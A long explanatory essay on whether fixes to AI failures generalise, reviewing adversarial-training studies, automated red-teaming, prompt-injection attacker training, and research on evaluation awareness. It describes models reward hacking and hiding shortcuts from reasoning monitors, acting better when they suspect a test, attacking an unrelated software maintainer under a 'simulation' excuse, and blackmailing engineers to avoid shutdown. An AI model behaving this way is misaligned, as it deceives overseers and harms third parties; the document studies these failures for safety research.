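Each fix blocks one option but leaves the goal unchanged. The AI then takes the best option left, which is likely to be very similar to the one the programmers just blocked. This is known as the nearest unblocked strategy. Similarly, plaintiffs in the construction cases alleged fraud when courts began rejecting their negligence claims.

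The article's other reason for expecting patches to fail is that human values are complicated. Suppose an AI has to make people smile, and it proposes pinning their lips back with metal. The programmers tell it to produce the brain states that usually cause smiles, and it proposes heroin. They rule out artificial drugs, and it proposes genetic changes that make the brain produce its own opiates. These patches fail even though the AI isn't resisting the programmers, because each instruction leaves out most of what people care about, and adding one missing item doesn't supply the others.

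The shutdown example assumes a system that searches widely for the best way to achieve a fixed goal. Most chatbot failures don't involve such a system. A model that explains poison gas to a tester probably has no goal that a refusal would block. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters that produce the answer, so it may weaken the general tendency to give such answers instead of penalising a single act. The assumption fits better when developers train an agent by rewarding it for completing long tasks, because an agent that loses one way of cheating still has a reason to find another.

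The assumption fits attackers best, because someone who wants the recipe does search for whatever works. Once a prompt about a retired chemist stops working, a retired pharmacist is an obvious next try. Patches can therefore seem to fail even on a model with no goals of its own, when a determined person is using it.

Arbital contrasts patching with "correlated coverage", in which getting some cases right means getting many others right too. For instance, a system that can prove several of the hardest theorems in mathematics probably wouldn't need separate training for each remaining branch. Experiments can measure how much of this coverage a fix provides, but the result depends on how different the new failures are from the old ones.

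| What the repaired model faces | In the chemist example | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| A new case of a known kind | A retired pharmacist in a story | With prompts from the same source that they kept out of training |
| A new kind of case | A dangerous request on another subject, with no story | With a benchmark or type of attack that played no part in training |
| An attacker who adapts | A tester who studies the new refusals and keeps rewriting the prompt | By having people or programs attack the repaired model |

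### Twenty rounds of trick questions

Researchers were studying this before chatbots became popular. They paid people to write questions that a language model would get wrong, then trained models on those questions. The first results were encouraging. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) applied this method to judging whether one statement follows from another. After three rounds of writing and training, the models were harder to fool, and training on the new examples also produced the best scores at the time on existing tests.

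A fairer comparison had less encouraging results. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 741 people to write either ordinary questions about Wikipedia passages or questions meant to fool a model, with a bonus for each one that did. Models trained on the trick questions usually did better on other trick questions than models trained on the ordinary ones, but they typically did worse on 12 other collections of questions, which included trivia, biomedicine and school textbooks.

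The experiment also separated the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the successful attempts. The researchers trained a model called RoBERTa on three sets of about 11,300 questions each, all about the same passages. They then tested it on ordinary questions from an older collection.

| Training questions | Exactly right on the older collection |
|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 51.0% |
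| A random selection from people trying to fool a model | 50.6% |
| Only the questions that did fool the model | 41.4% |

Trying to fool the model did almost no damage here, but keeping only the questions that fooled it lowered the score by about nine percentage points. Two other models also did much worse when they trained only on those questions. This is the closest the older research comes to directly measuring the selection effect in the find-and-fix cycle, where a developer trains on the prompts that made the model fail and never sees the others. Some of the drop may come from questions with a wrong answer marked as correct, since these would have counted as fooling the model and the team had other people check only about a fifth of the questions.

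Mixing in 23,100 questions from the older collection brought all three versions to about 73% on that test. However, models trained on the mixture that included trick questions still tended to do worse on the 12 other collections.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that one round was too few, so for *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) they ran 20, again on whether a statement follows from a passage. In every round, they collected 550 statements in each of three ways. One group of workers wrote statements without a model. Another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Experts wrote about 1,000 test statements without trying to fool any model.

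Training on ordinary statements gave the best results for the first four rounds, but then progress slowed. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements written to fool the retrained model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements, even though it had about 10% fewer usable examples. The error rate of the model trained on statements written to fool an unchanging model was in between. A likely reason is that workers facing an unchanging model can repeat a trick for as long as it earns a bonus, while retraining forces them to find new ones. The statements written to fool the retrained model were indeed more varied in vocabulary and grammar than the ordinary ones.

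The two studies are largely compatible. Wallace and colleagues tested their model on new statements about the same ten passages used in training, whereas Kaushik's models were tested on unfamiliar collections. The validation scores of Wallace's model were also levelling off by the twentieth round. Together the studies suggest that many varied rounds of correction help with new cases of a known kind, and that a single round can make a model worse at everything else.

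### A story in which nobody gets hurt

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted AI systems that people could trust even where one failure would be a catastrophe. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a harmless stand-in for such a system, a model that had to continue a story without injuring any characters. A second model, the classifier, scored each continuation for the risk of an injury and blocked it if the score was too high.

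The researchers attacked and retrained the classifier three times. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that it missed. In the second, a language model paraphrased those examples, and in the third, the contractors used a tool that suggested wording changes. After the three rounds, the average time to find a failure had risen from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

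None of this affected the results on ordinary stories. Out of 100,033 continuations, 2,447 contained an injury, and both the original classifier and the final one missed two of these. The filter blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations, but the program could write another each time. Readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. A chatbot that blocks a quarter of harmless requests can't work around this as easily.

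The failures that contractors found in the final classifier were also milder. In one, a dead woman sees her father smiling at her in the afterlife, which implies that he is dead too. But when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they found failures that involved direct injuries, so the milder examples reflected the contractors' habits as well as the classifier's improvement.

In one case, retraining a classifier closed some gaps without opening many new ones, which is evidence against the idea that patches just replace one weakness with another. Examples that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so most of the remaining weaknesses had been there from the start.

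Still, 26 minutes is very little protection against a catastrophe. The time would have to double another 11 times to reach about 900 hours. A later system, the prototype of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the attackers in that test wanted something much more specific than any injury in a story.

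### Ten failures, repaired by machine

AI agents can now try far more repairs than a human team could. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* describes a 2026 project in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods (1,601 in total), tried them on a small model for about half an hour each and shared the results.

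The agents knew their scores on three to five benchmarks but never saw the test questions. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined these figures with a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't score well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others. A method that closes 40%, 40% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks scores about 25%, the cube root of their product. If it makes no progress on the third, it scores zero.

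For each failure, the researchers also held back one benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The top-scoring method improved on the original model's result on all ten of these hidden benchmarks. Some were close to the training benchmarks, such as the one for power-seeking, which used new games of the same type. Others were quite different, such as the one for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the material it is reading. The agents worked on text tasks for that failure, but the hidden benchmark tested a model using tools.

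The selected methods also reduced nearly all the failures in conversations where another AI invented new scenarios to provoke them. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The most useful result on selection came from showing each team of agents its score on only one benchmark. One team worked on prompt injection, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it could see. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% of one gap and made the other 11.9% worse. The researchers then ran three more teams on jailbreaks, with one benchmark each. All three improved on their own benchmark, but their average change on the others was close to zero.

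Like these teams, a developer that finds failures through only one source may see its failure rate fall steadily while the model hardly improves on anything else. If the developer uses several different sources, a method that improves results on all of them is more likely to have changed something the failures have in common.

The repairs probably had side effects. Scores for following precise instructions fell after the chosen repair for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but this check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points.

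The gains also levelled off. On a scale from 1 (safe) to 10, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception in the invented scenarios. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7, about the same given the margin of error. For prompt injection, the middle method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. Further improvement on the benchmarks therefore added little safety in new situations, although Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of these two failures.

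To test whether fixing one failure makes others worse, the researchers had agents work on ten failures at once in two larger models for a week. Out of 567 repaired versions, only two were significantly worse on any of the ten. Smaller setbacks were common, but the best version of each model improved on all ten. Most of the rejected versions were rejected for over-refusal. The agents were optimising the same audit that measured their success, so the results are better evidence about trade-offs between known failures than about unknown ones.

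Nobody has tested Arbital's warning that a system which needed repeated patching at one level of ability will probably fail badly at a much higher level. Chen and colleagues trained the larger models afresh with the same methods, rather than repairing a model and then making it more capable. They also didn't check whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. And the agents have no benchmark to work on for a failure that nobody has identified.

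### Attack, repair and attack again

In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated the full cycle on four models with at least 14 billion parameters each. As with Safin-1.5, the system attacked each model, retrained it and kept an update only if the model became safer and stayed about as useful. It accepted one round of repairs for one model, two rounds for two models and three for the fourth, then stopped because no further update met these conditions.

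The table gives averages for the four models, calculated from the results in *ReSI*.

| Test | Relation to the training | Attacks that succeeded before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | New prompts from the same source | 33.4% | 1.0% | 97% |
| H-CoT | A type of attack left out of training | 88.0% | 7.0% | 92% |
| X-Teaming | Another type left out, which adapts over several turns | 86.0% | 31.5% | 63% |

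This is strong evidence that fixes can carry over to new kinds of attack. They carried over less well to X-Teaming, an attack the system had never tried, which still succeeded against the repaired models between 17% and 43% of the time. The system measured its progress on prompts from the same source as its training data, and hardly any of those still worked by the end. It probably stopped partly because it could measure few remaining failures, even though X-Teaming still worked on every model.

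Blocking familiar attacks doesn't guarantee any of this carry-over. Zheng and colleagues also repaired one of the models, Ministral, with an older automated method. This cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 85% to 20%, but that of X-Teaming only from 100% to 96%. With *ReSI*'s own method, X-Teaming succeeded 28% of the time.

The side effects differed between models. Two of the four answered more harmless requests after the repair, while the share answered by the other two fell by 2.8 percentage points. All four became slightly worse at following instructions, by 1.3 to 2.1 points. Ministral also lost 5 points on a test of difficult science questions, while the other three stayed level or improved.

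*ARES* made only one repair between its first and second searches, and the failure rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The repair used about 4,000 machine-written attacks to retrain both a small model and the reward model, the program that scores the small model's answers during training. Safe answers rose from 79% to 97% on one outside benchmark and from 75% to 95% on another, while wrongful refusals rose from 7% to 10%. The second search used the same kinds of topic, persona and tactic as the first, so the 4.3% mostly measures failures on new cases of a known kind. *ARES* covers only single requests and isn't designed to stop some specialised jailbreaks.

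A skewed sample of failures helped here. The repaired model gave safe answers on the two benchmarks 97% and 95% of the time when the search concentrated on the model's weak points, compared with 91% and 88% when it sampled evenly. This differs from Kaushik's result, probably because *ARES* mixed its attacks with ordinary helpful examples and because these benchmarks also consist of hostile prompts.

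### When the attacker adapts

Attackers who can study a defence and adjust to it have defeated many published defences. A developer can prepare for this by training an attacking model alongside the model it targets. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for prompt injection. The attacking model earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defending models earned rewards for resisting them and finishing their original task. OpenAI trained the attacker with about as much computing power as it had used for the same stage of training its recent commercial models.

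The finished attacker found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI had already trained several of those models against weaker versions of the attacker, but resisting the weaker versions hadn't made them safe from the finished one.

OpenAI then used the attacker to train GPT-5.6. To test whether the training carried over, it trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. It also left whole types of task out of training, including programming by AI agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and up to 89% in one. In a separate exercise with new scenarios, the attacker succeeded less than 4% of the time.

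These are large gains, but OpenAI had used the same attacker in training. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack from a 2025 competition, but human testers had written those attacks for earlier models and had no chance to adapt them to this one. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute attacked GPT-5.6 directly and repeatedly succeeded, though they used jailbreaks, which OpenAI's attacker had been trained on less than prompt injection.

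Current models also differ in how well they withstand the same adaptive attack. Zheng and colleagues ran the X-Teaming attack against four leading models from different companies. It succeeded 57% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant, and 85% against the least resistant. All four models repaired with *ReSI* resisted the attack better than GPT-5.6 Luna, although several were much smaller. This comparison covers only one published attack, so it can't show which model is safest overall.

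A developer can't rely on attacks that someone else has found, either. When OpenAI trained an early version of its attacker against nine models, some attacks that worked on one model failed on others. A developer could therefore fix every jailbreak published for a competitor's model and still leave weaknesses in its own model that nobody has looked for.

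## Do fixes remove a failure or only its visible signs?

A developer can also wrongly think it has fixed a failure. Training changes a model in response to what tests and monitors detect. They detect less misbehaviour when the model behaves better, but also when it misbehaves in ways they miss.

Suppose an AI programming agent takes a dishonest shortcut in 100 of every 1,000 tasks, for instance by writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. In 80 of these cases it mentions the shortcut in its written reasoning, where a monitor flags it. The developer trains the agent until the monitor flags only 20 in every 1,000 tasks. At least three changes could produce that result.

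| Effect of the training | Flagged | Missed | All shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| The model takes fewer shortcuts, whether or not it mentions them | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| It takes fewer of the shortcuts it mentions and just as many of the others | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| It takes as many as before but mentions few of them | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The number of flagged shortcuts falls by three-quarters in every row. In the last row, the model takes as many shortcuts as before, and training has only reduced the share that the monitor catches from 80% to 20%.

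A fix can remove the visible signs of a failure without removing the failure itself, even if the model doesn't intend to hide anything. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, and a shortcut that nobody notices can score as well as honest work. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares the risk to punishing a cheat, who may just take more care not to get caught.

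### A penalty in the wrong place

Google accidentally produced something like the case in the last row. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

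Over the run, words related to hacking (the usual term for such shortcuts) became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that tend to go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, became 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have become about four times as common, while the ones the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because the 26% measures signs of shortcuts, not the shortcuts themselves. A developer who counted only the words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown.

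The penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. It is less clear that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, since ordinary training can also reinforce a shortcut that works. The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any product. It also doesn't show whether penalising only a model's actions would make its reasoning less open.

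Google cites this result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI likewise urges developers not to penalise the reasoning, so that people can still use it to find out why a model acted as it did. This advice seems right, but it protects only one source of evidence. If a developer penalises the behaviour its other tests detect, it can't tell from those tests alone whether the behaviour has gone.

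### Training a model not to deceive

OpenAI and Apollo Research ran into this difficulty when they tried to reduce scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They then trained the models o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short set of rules before acting. The rules prohibited covert actions and strategic deception, and required the model to report any violations. If it couldn't follow the rules, it had to refuse the task and say so.

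The tests covered more than 180 situations, which other researchers had built separately from the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, although a few serious failures remained. This is an excellent result compared with those from the experiments on new kinds of failure.

The training helped less on conversations that resembled real use. On OpenAI's separate test for everyday deception, such as telling a user that code now works when it doesn't, the rate fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two tests use different methods, so the reductions aren't directly comparable, but the gap between a fall by a factor of about 30 and one by a factor of about two still needs explaining. OpenAI says it doesn't fully understand the difference. One possibility is that the models more often recognised the elaborate situations as tests.

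The researchers edited the models' reasoning to check whether recognising a test affected their behaviour. Removing remarks about a possible test made covert actions more common, and inserting such remarks made covert actions rarer. The anti-scheming training had also made the models more likely to recognise tests, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

Ordinary training to make models more capable had the same effect on awareness, so a developer can't avoid the problem just by giving up anti-scheming training. OpenAI had no evidence that the models then in use could suddenly start scheming in seriously harmful ways. It was concerned that with later models, the usual method of training until the bad behaviour is no longer visible could produce a more careful schemer.

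### Right answers, wrong actions

A failure can also survive because the developer looks for it in the wrong setting. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, which was running the exercise.)

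Its researchers then replayed the episode in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. In some runs the model continued its task, and in others the researchers asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

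With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the limits. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section to the summary with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when questioned, that an attack would do real harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

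In this case the model hadn't learned to conceal anything from the researchers, who could read its reasoning and watch every step, but Mythos 5 would still have scored well on a test made up of questions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they would need details of that training to check. If they are right, a developer could train on chat-like requests and see failures disappear from chat-like tests while much of the same misbehaviour remains in its agents' work.

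Asking the model to explain itself wouldn't have helped much either. Mythos 5 often wrote, on very poor grounds, that the maintainer was part of the simulation. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, but a human programmer who uses an AI assistant would have the same file.

Bad reasoning of this kind can also mislead a monitor. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of other incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during an exercise. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they would have missed this incident because they accepted the claim that everything was a simulation. If monitors miss reckless acts that come with a plausible excuse, fixes based on what they flag will tend to leave those acts in place.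 Anthropic did check whether its training was making such excuses more common, and found that they hadn't increased during the training runs it examined.

### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, and they also wrote more often that they might be in a test. The researchers had no attacks by Opus 5.5 to analyse. They think its suspicion that it was being tested may explain part of the improvement, since models that suspected a test generally didn't attack. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

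The measured attack rate can fall sharply just because a model takes more of its runs to be tests. Suppose a model attacks in 50% of the runs it takes to be real and 5% of those it takes to be tests. If it takes 20% of the runs to be tests, it attacks in 41% overall. If the next version takes 80% of them to be tests, the rate drops to 14%, although it would attack just as often as before in a situation it thought was real.

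XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports two possible explanations for the lower rates, and both could be true. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while UK AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test.

Anthropic has some evidence for its view. In Anthropic's simulation of the software library incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The latter two models also did best on a new held-out test of biased reasoning, the habit of interpreting evidence to justify carrying on. Adding more safety exercises to the training reduced biased reasoning on that test. This is better evidence than a falling attack rate alone, because it links the improvement to a particular change in training.

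But recognising a simulation doesn't always make a model behave better. In Anthropic's test, the newer models took harmful action only after writing, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. A model may attack more freely if it thinks nobody real can get hurt, or hold back if it thinks somebody is checking its conduct. So a test could make a model look worse or better than it would be in real use. UK AISI recommends taking the misbehaviour seriously anyway, partly because some models have also written that real situations were simulations.

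### How to recognise a real improvement

A falling failure rate is still some evidence of progress. Many failures involve no awareness of a test, and a model that has learned to check its code will produce fewer false reports whether or not it is being tested. OpenAI's everyday deception test is encouraging because its conversations resembled real use and the deception rate still fell by more than half.

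More realistic tests make models' awareness of being tested less of a problem. UK AISI built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models considered that they might be in a test much less often than they did in the simpler tool it was based on. But when asked directly, every model in one UK AISI study could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from records of real use. A model can have this ability without using it, so *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separately measures how often models mention a test without prompting. The case study also warns that some tasks may always look suspicious. For example, a model has good reason to suspect a test if it has to make a kind of high-stakes decision that developers don't yet let models make.

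For the same reason, keeping a test secret is sensible but not enough. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats awareness as any dependence of behaviour on features that distinguish tests from ordinary use, such as the structure of the prompts, so a model can be aware of a test without being told about it. The model may have overfitted to test-like prompts, or it may behave well in tests in order to pursue a different aim elsewhere. These explanations have very different implications, but the paper argues that they can't be distinguished by behaviour within the test.

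Evidence from outside the test can help. For example, OpenAI compared its predictions from simulated conversations with the rates of misbehaviour after release, although this comparison can't reveal misbehaviour that monitors also miss in real use.

Researchers can also look for unspoken awareness by reading a model's internal activity. LessWrong writer cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the findings. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

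A more direct check is to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and see whether the misbehaviour comes back. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues, who changed a model's internal activity and made it behave more as it does in real use. If a repaired model still behaves well after such a change, its developer has much better reason to believe the repair worked.

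These methods are still imprecise. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity during its incident, the results only weakly suggested that the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation differed from its internal state. Knowing how often a model recognises a test also isn't enough to correct a failure rate, because the correction depends on how that recognition changes the model's behaviour. As cheema points out, Anthropic's safety report for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of that effect.

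## What changes to the process would correct the skew?

Some remedies help the developer estimate more accurately how often each failure happens. Others change where the developer looks for failures or how broadly it fixes them. Courts and legislatures have long used versions of several of these remedies, but most of the evidence from AI dates from 2026.

### Weighting the reports

In the example of the million conversations, people reported half the harmful answers but only one in a thousand wrongful refusals. The developer can therefore count each reported harmful answer as two and each reported refusal as 1,000. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, because the weight is 1 divided by the chance that somebody reports the failure.

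| | Reports | Chance of a report | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 50 | 1 in 2 | 2 | 100 |
| Wrongful refusals | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The estimates match the true totals exactly only because the example uses average numbers of reports. The developer could easily have received 7 or 13 reports of refusals by chance, and would then have estimated 7,000 or 13,000 refusals. The estimate for harmful answers would typically be off by only about 10.

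A wrong guess about the reporting rate causes a larger error. If people report one refusal in 5,000 rather than one in 1,000, the same ten reports represent 50,000 refusals rather than 10,000, and the developer couldn't detect the mistake from the reports. Reporting rates also differ between users. Suppose half of the 10,000 refusals affect programmers, who report one in 500, and half affect novelists, who never report any. All ten reports then come from programmers. A weight of 1,000 still gives the right total, but the developer will think that novelists have no problem.

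Weighting can't correct for a kind of failure that nobody reports, because zero reports times any weight is zero. GPT-5.1's habit of using its browser as a calculator probably went almost unreported.

The developer can learn how often each failure happens by reviewing a random sample of real conversations. A sample of 20,000 from the million would contain about 200 wrongful refusals, enough to estimate the total to within about 700. It would contain only about two harmful answers, and one such sample in seven would contain none. Random review therefore works best for common, mild failures, and reports are still the better source for rare, shocking ones.

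A person spending two minutes on each conversation would need about 670 hours to review 20,000 of them. Software can review them faster but may miss the same things the developer's monitors miss. Both methods require reading private conversations. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers regularly publish how well their models adhere to every behaviour set out in their written rules, including results from monitoring after release. That would give outsiders more evidence than notable incidents provide.

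Even with good estimates, the developer still has to work out how to fix the problems. Ten reported refusals may represent 10,000, but training on the same ten a thousand times would teach the model little about the other 9,990.

### Searching for kinds of request

Random sampling also finds unusual failures slowly, and a search for jailbreaks tends to find prompts that no ordinary person would type. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a middle course, which is to search for categories of ordinary request that often draw a bad answer, such as requests in Chinese about family roles.

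1. The researchers collected 1.4 million messages from public collections of chatbot conversations. A language model described each message with ten features, such as its language, topic, tone or format.
2. They trained one small model to propose realistic combinations of features, which are the categories, and another to write realistic requests that fit a category.
3. For each of 12 principles, such as "The assistant should not be sexist", they trained a program to score how badly an answer broke it.
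4. To test a category, they generated 16 requests, collected the target model's answers and averaged the scores.
5. They then searched for the categories with the worst averages.

They did the last step in two ways. The first rewarded the category-writing model for proposing categories that scored badly. The second kept the five worst exchanges found so far and asked a language model what the requests had in common. This method then tried new requests with only some of those features, along with random ones, and again kept the worst five. A filter could discard requests that openly asked for bad behaviour.

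The search found some odd failures. GPT-4.1 Mini often recommended homemade blades and lockpicks when asked for a numbered list of prison survival tools. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested insurance fraud when asked about grey-market car businesses, which are unofficial but legal. When asked for an essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote as if recalling its own childhood in China.

Both methods beat random search in every comparison, using the same number of requests to the target model (102,400, enough for random search to try 6,400 categories). On the principle against advocating AI supremacy, the worst category that random search found for GPT-4.1 Mini scored about 1.5, while the two methods found categories scoring 10.9 and 10.1. This gap shows that a developer could review a large random sample and miss whole categories of failure, though the scores have no natural unit and so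 don't show how many more bad answers users would get.

The search is also skewed, because it targets the worst categories rather than the most common ones. The developer can partly correct this by checking what share of real requests falls into each category. If one request in a million is about prison survival tools and half of the answers recommend weapons, a service with a billion daily requests gives 500 such answers a day.

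None of the 12 principles concerned needless refusals, so a developer who used only these would still not learn where a model refuses needlessly. In principle, the same method could search for categories of harmless requests that a model refuses. Rahn and colleagues left training on the categories to future work, so nobody yet knows whether fixes based on them generalise better than fixes based on single prompts.

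### Writing the rule before the cases arrive

A legislature can consider the novelist and the poisoner together and write a rule for both without waiting for a dispute. But Caputo cites Hart's warning that anyone who regulates the future has two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Before a chatbot's release, its developer may not know that people will pose as novelists to get recipes. It may also not have decided how much chemistry to allow in a novel.

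In *Case Law versus Statute Law*, Ponzetto and Fernandez (2008) compare the two systems using a model where appeal judges have different preferences but precedent partly binds them. The judges' decisions gradually make the law more efficient and more predictable, while a statute doesn't tend to improve this way. Case law is therefore better if the best rule never changes, even if the legislature represents the public better than individual judges do. The best rule for AI behaviour rarely stays the same, because a new AI model may be able to give dangerous help that the last one couldn't.

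Many AI companies now both write down how a model should behave, in a document such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, and train the model on cases. But people and programs can interpret written rules differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) measured this disagreement on 5,000 scenarios and reworded some rules to reduce it without changing their meaning much.

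### Do reasons work better than examples?

When judges write down their reasons, later courts can see which facts mattered. If a model could learn from reasons too, the developer would have more control over how broadly a fix applies.

Anthropic tested this on a failure it had found in its Claude 4 models, which in fictional scenarios sometimes blackmailed the engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these answers reduced it to about 1%.

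The best training set contained no such scenarios and instead had the assistant giving careful advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas. It matched the 1% with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on good behaviour in near-copies of the test had improved the test score but not the results on held-out audits.

The reasons may not account for all of the improvement. To produce the advice, Claude rewrote every answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19%. The rewriting could have improved the answers in ways unrelated to the reasons.

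In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) varied the reasons more cleanly. They first trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained an assistant's preferences for some cheeses by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by pro-American values. They then trained both copies on identical examples of the assistant preferring those cheeses. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. Because the examples were identical, the documents must have determined what general lesson each copy learned.

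They also tried documents and examples together on tests like Anthropic's. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. With examples alone, even with written reasoning, it fell to 48% and 14%.

Explaining the rules also made a model less likely to misuse them. A model trained on five rules alone reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions 20% of the time. Adding many detailed subrules reduced this to 12%, and adding explanations reduced it to 2%. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes one such reinterpretation, in which a model treated its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent. Concrete guidance also worked better than general principles such as behaving like an ethical human.

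Some of the benefit that other studies attribute to reasons might not depend on what the reasons say. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) describes a small model trained on maths problems with the final answer in a box. When asked other kinds of question, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers. That rose to 94.5% when every training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always puts its final answer in a box. But an irrelevant opening sentence about the question being one of a larger set also raised the figure, to 62.5%, and the researchers can't explain why.

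A few contrary examples can also override a principle. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented task in which a model chose ships for trade routes and could either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit. The researchers trained the model on a large set of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the training examples favoured profit over the charter instead, it followed the charter 13% of the time, though in conversation it endorsed the charter about as much as before.

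In another experiment, the final examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another, so written rules helped but didn't replace demonstrations. Baines and colleagues accept that AI companies may use better methods, but a few hundred hasty fixes could still plausibly weaken a principle that a developer had put far more effort into teaching.

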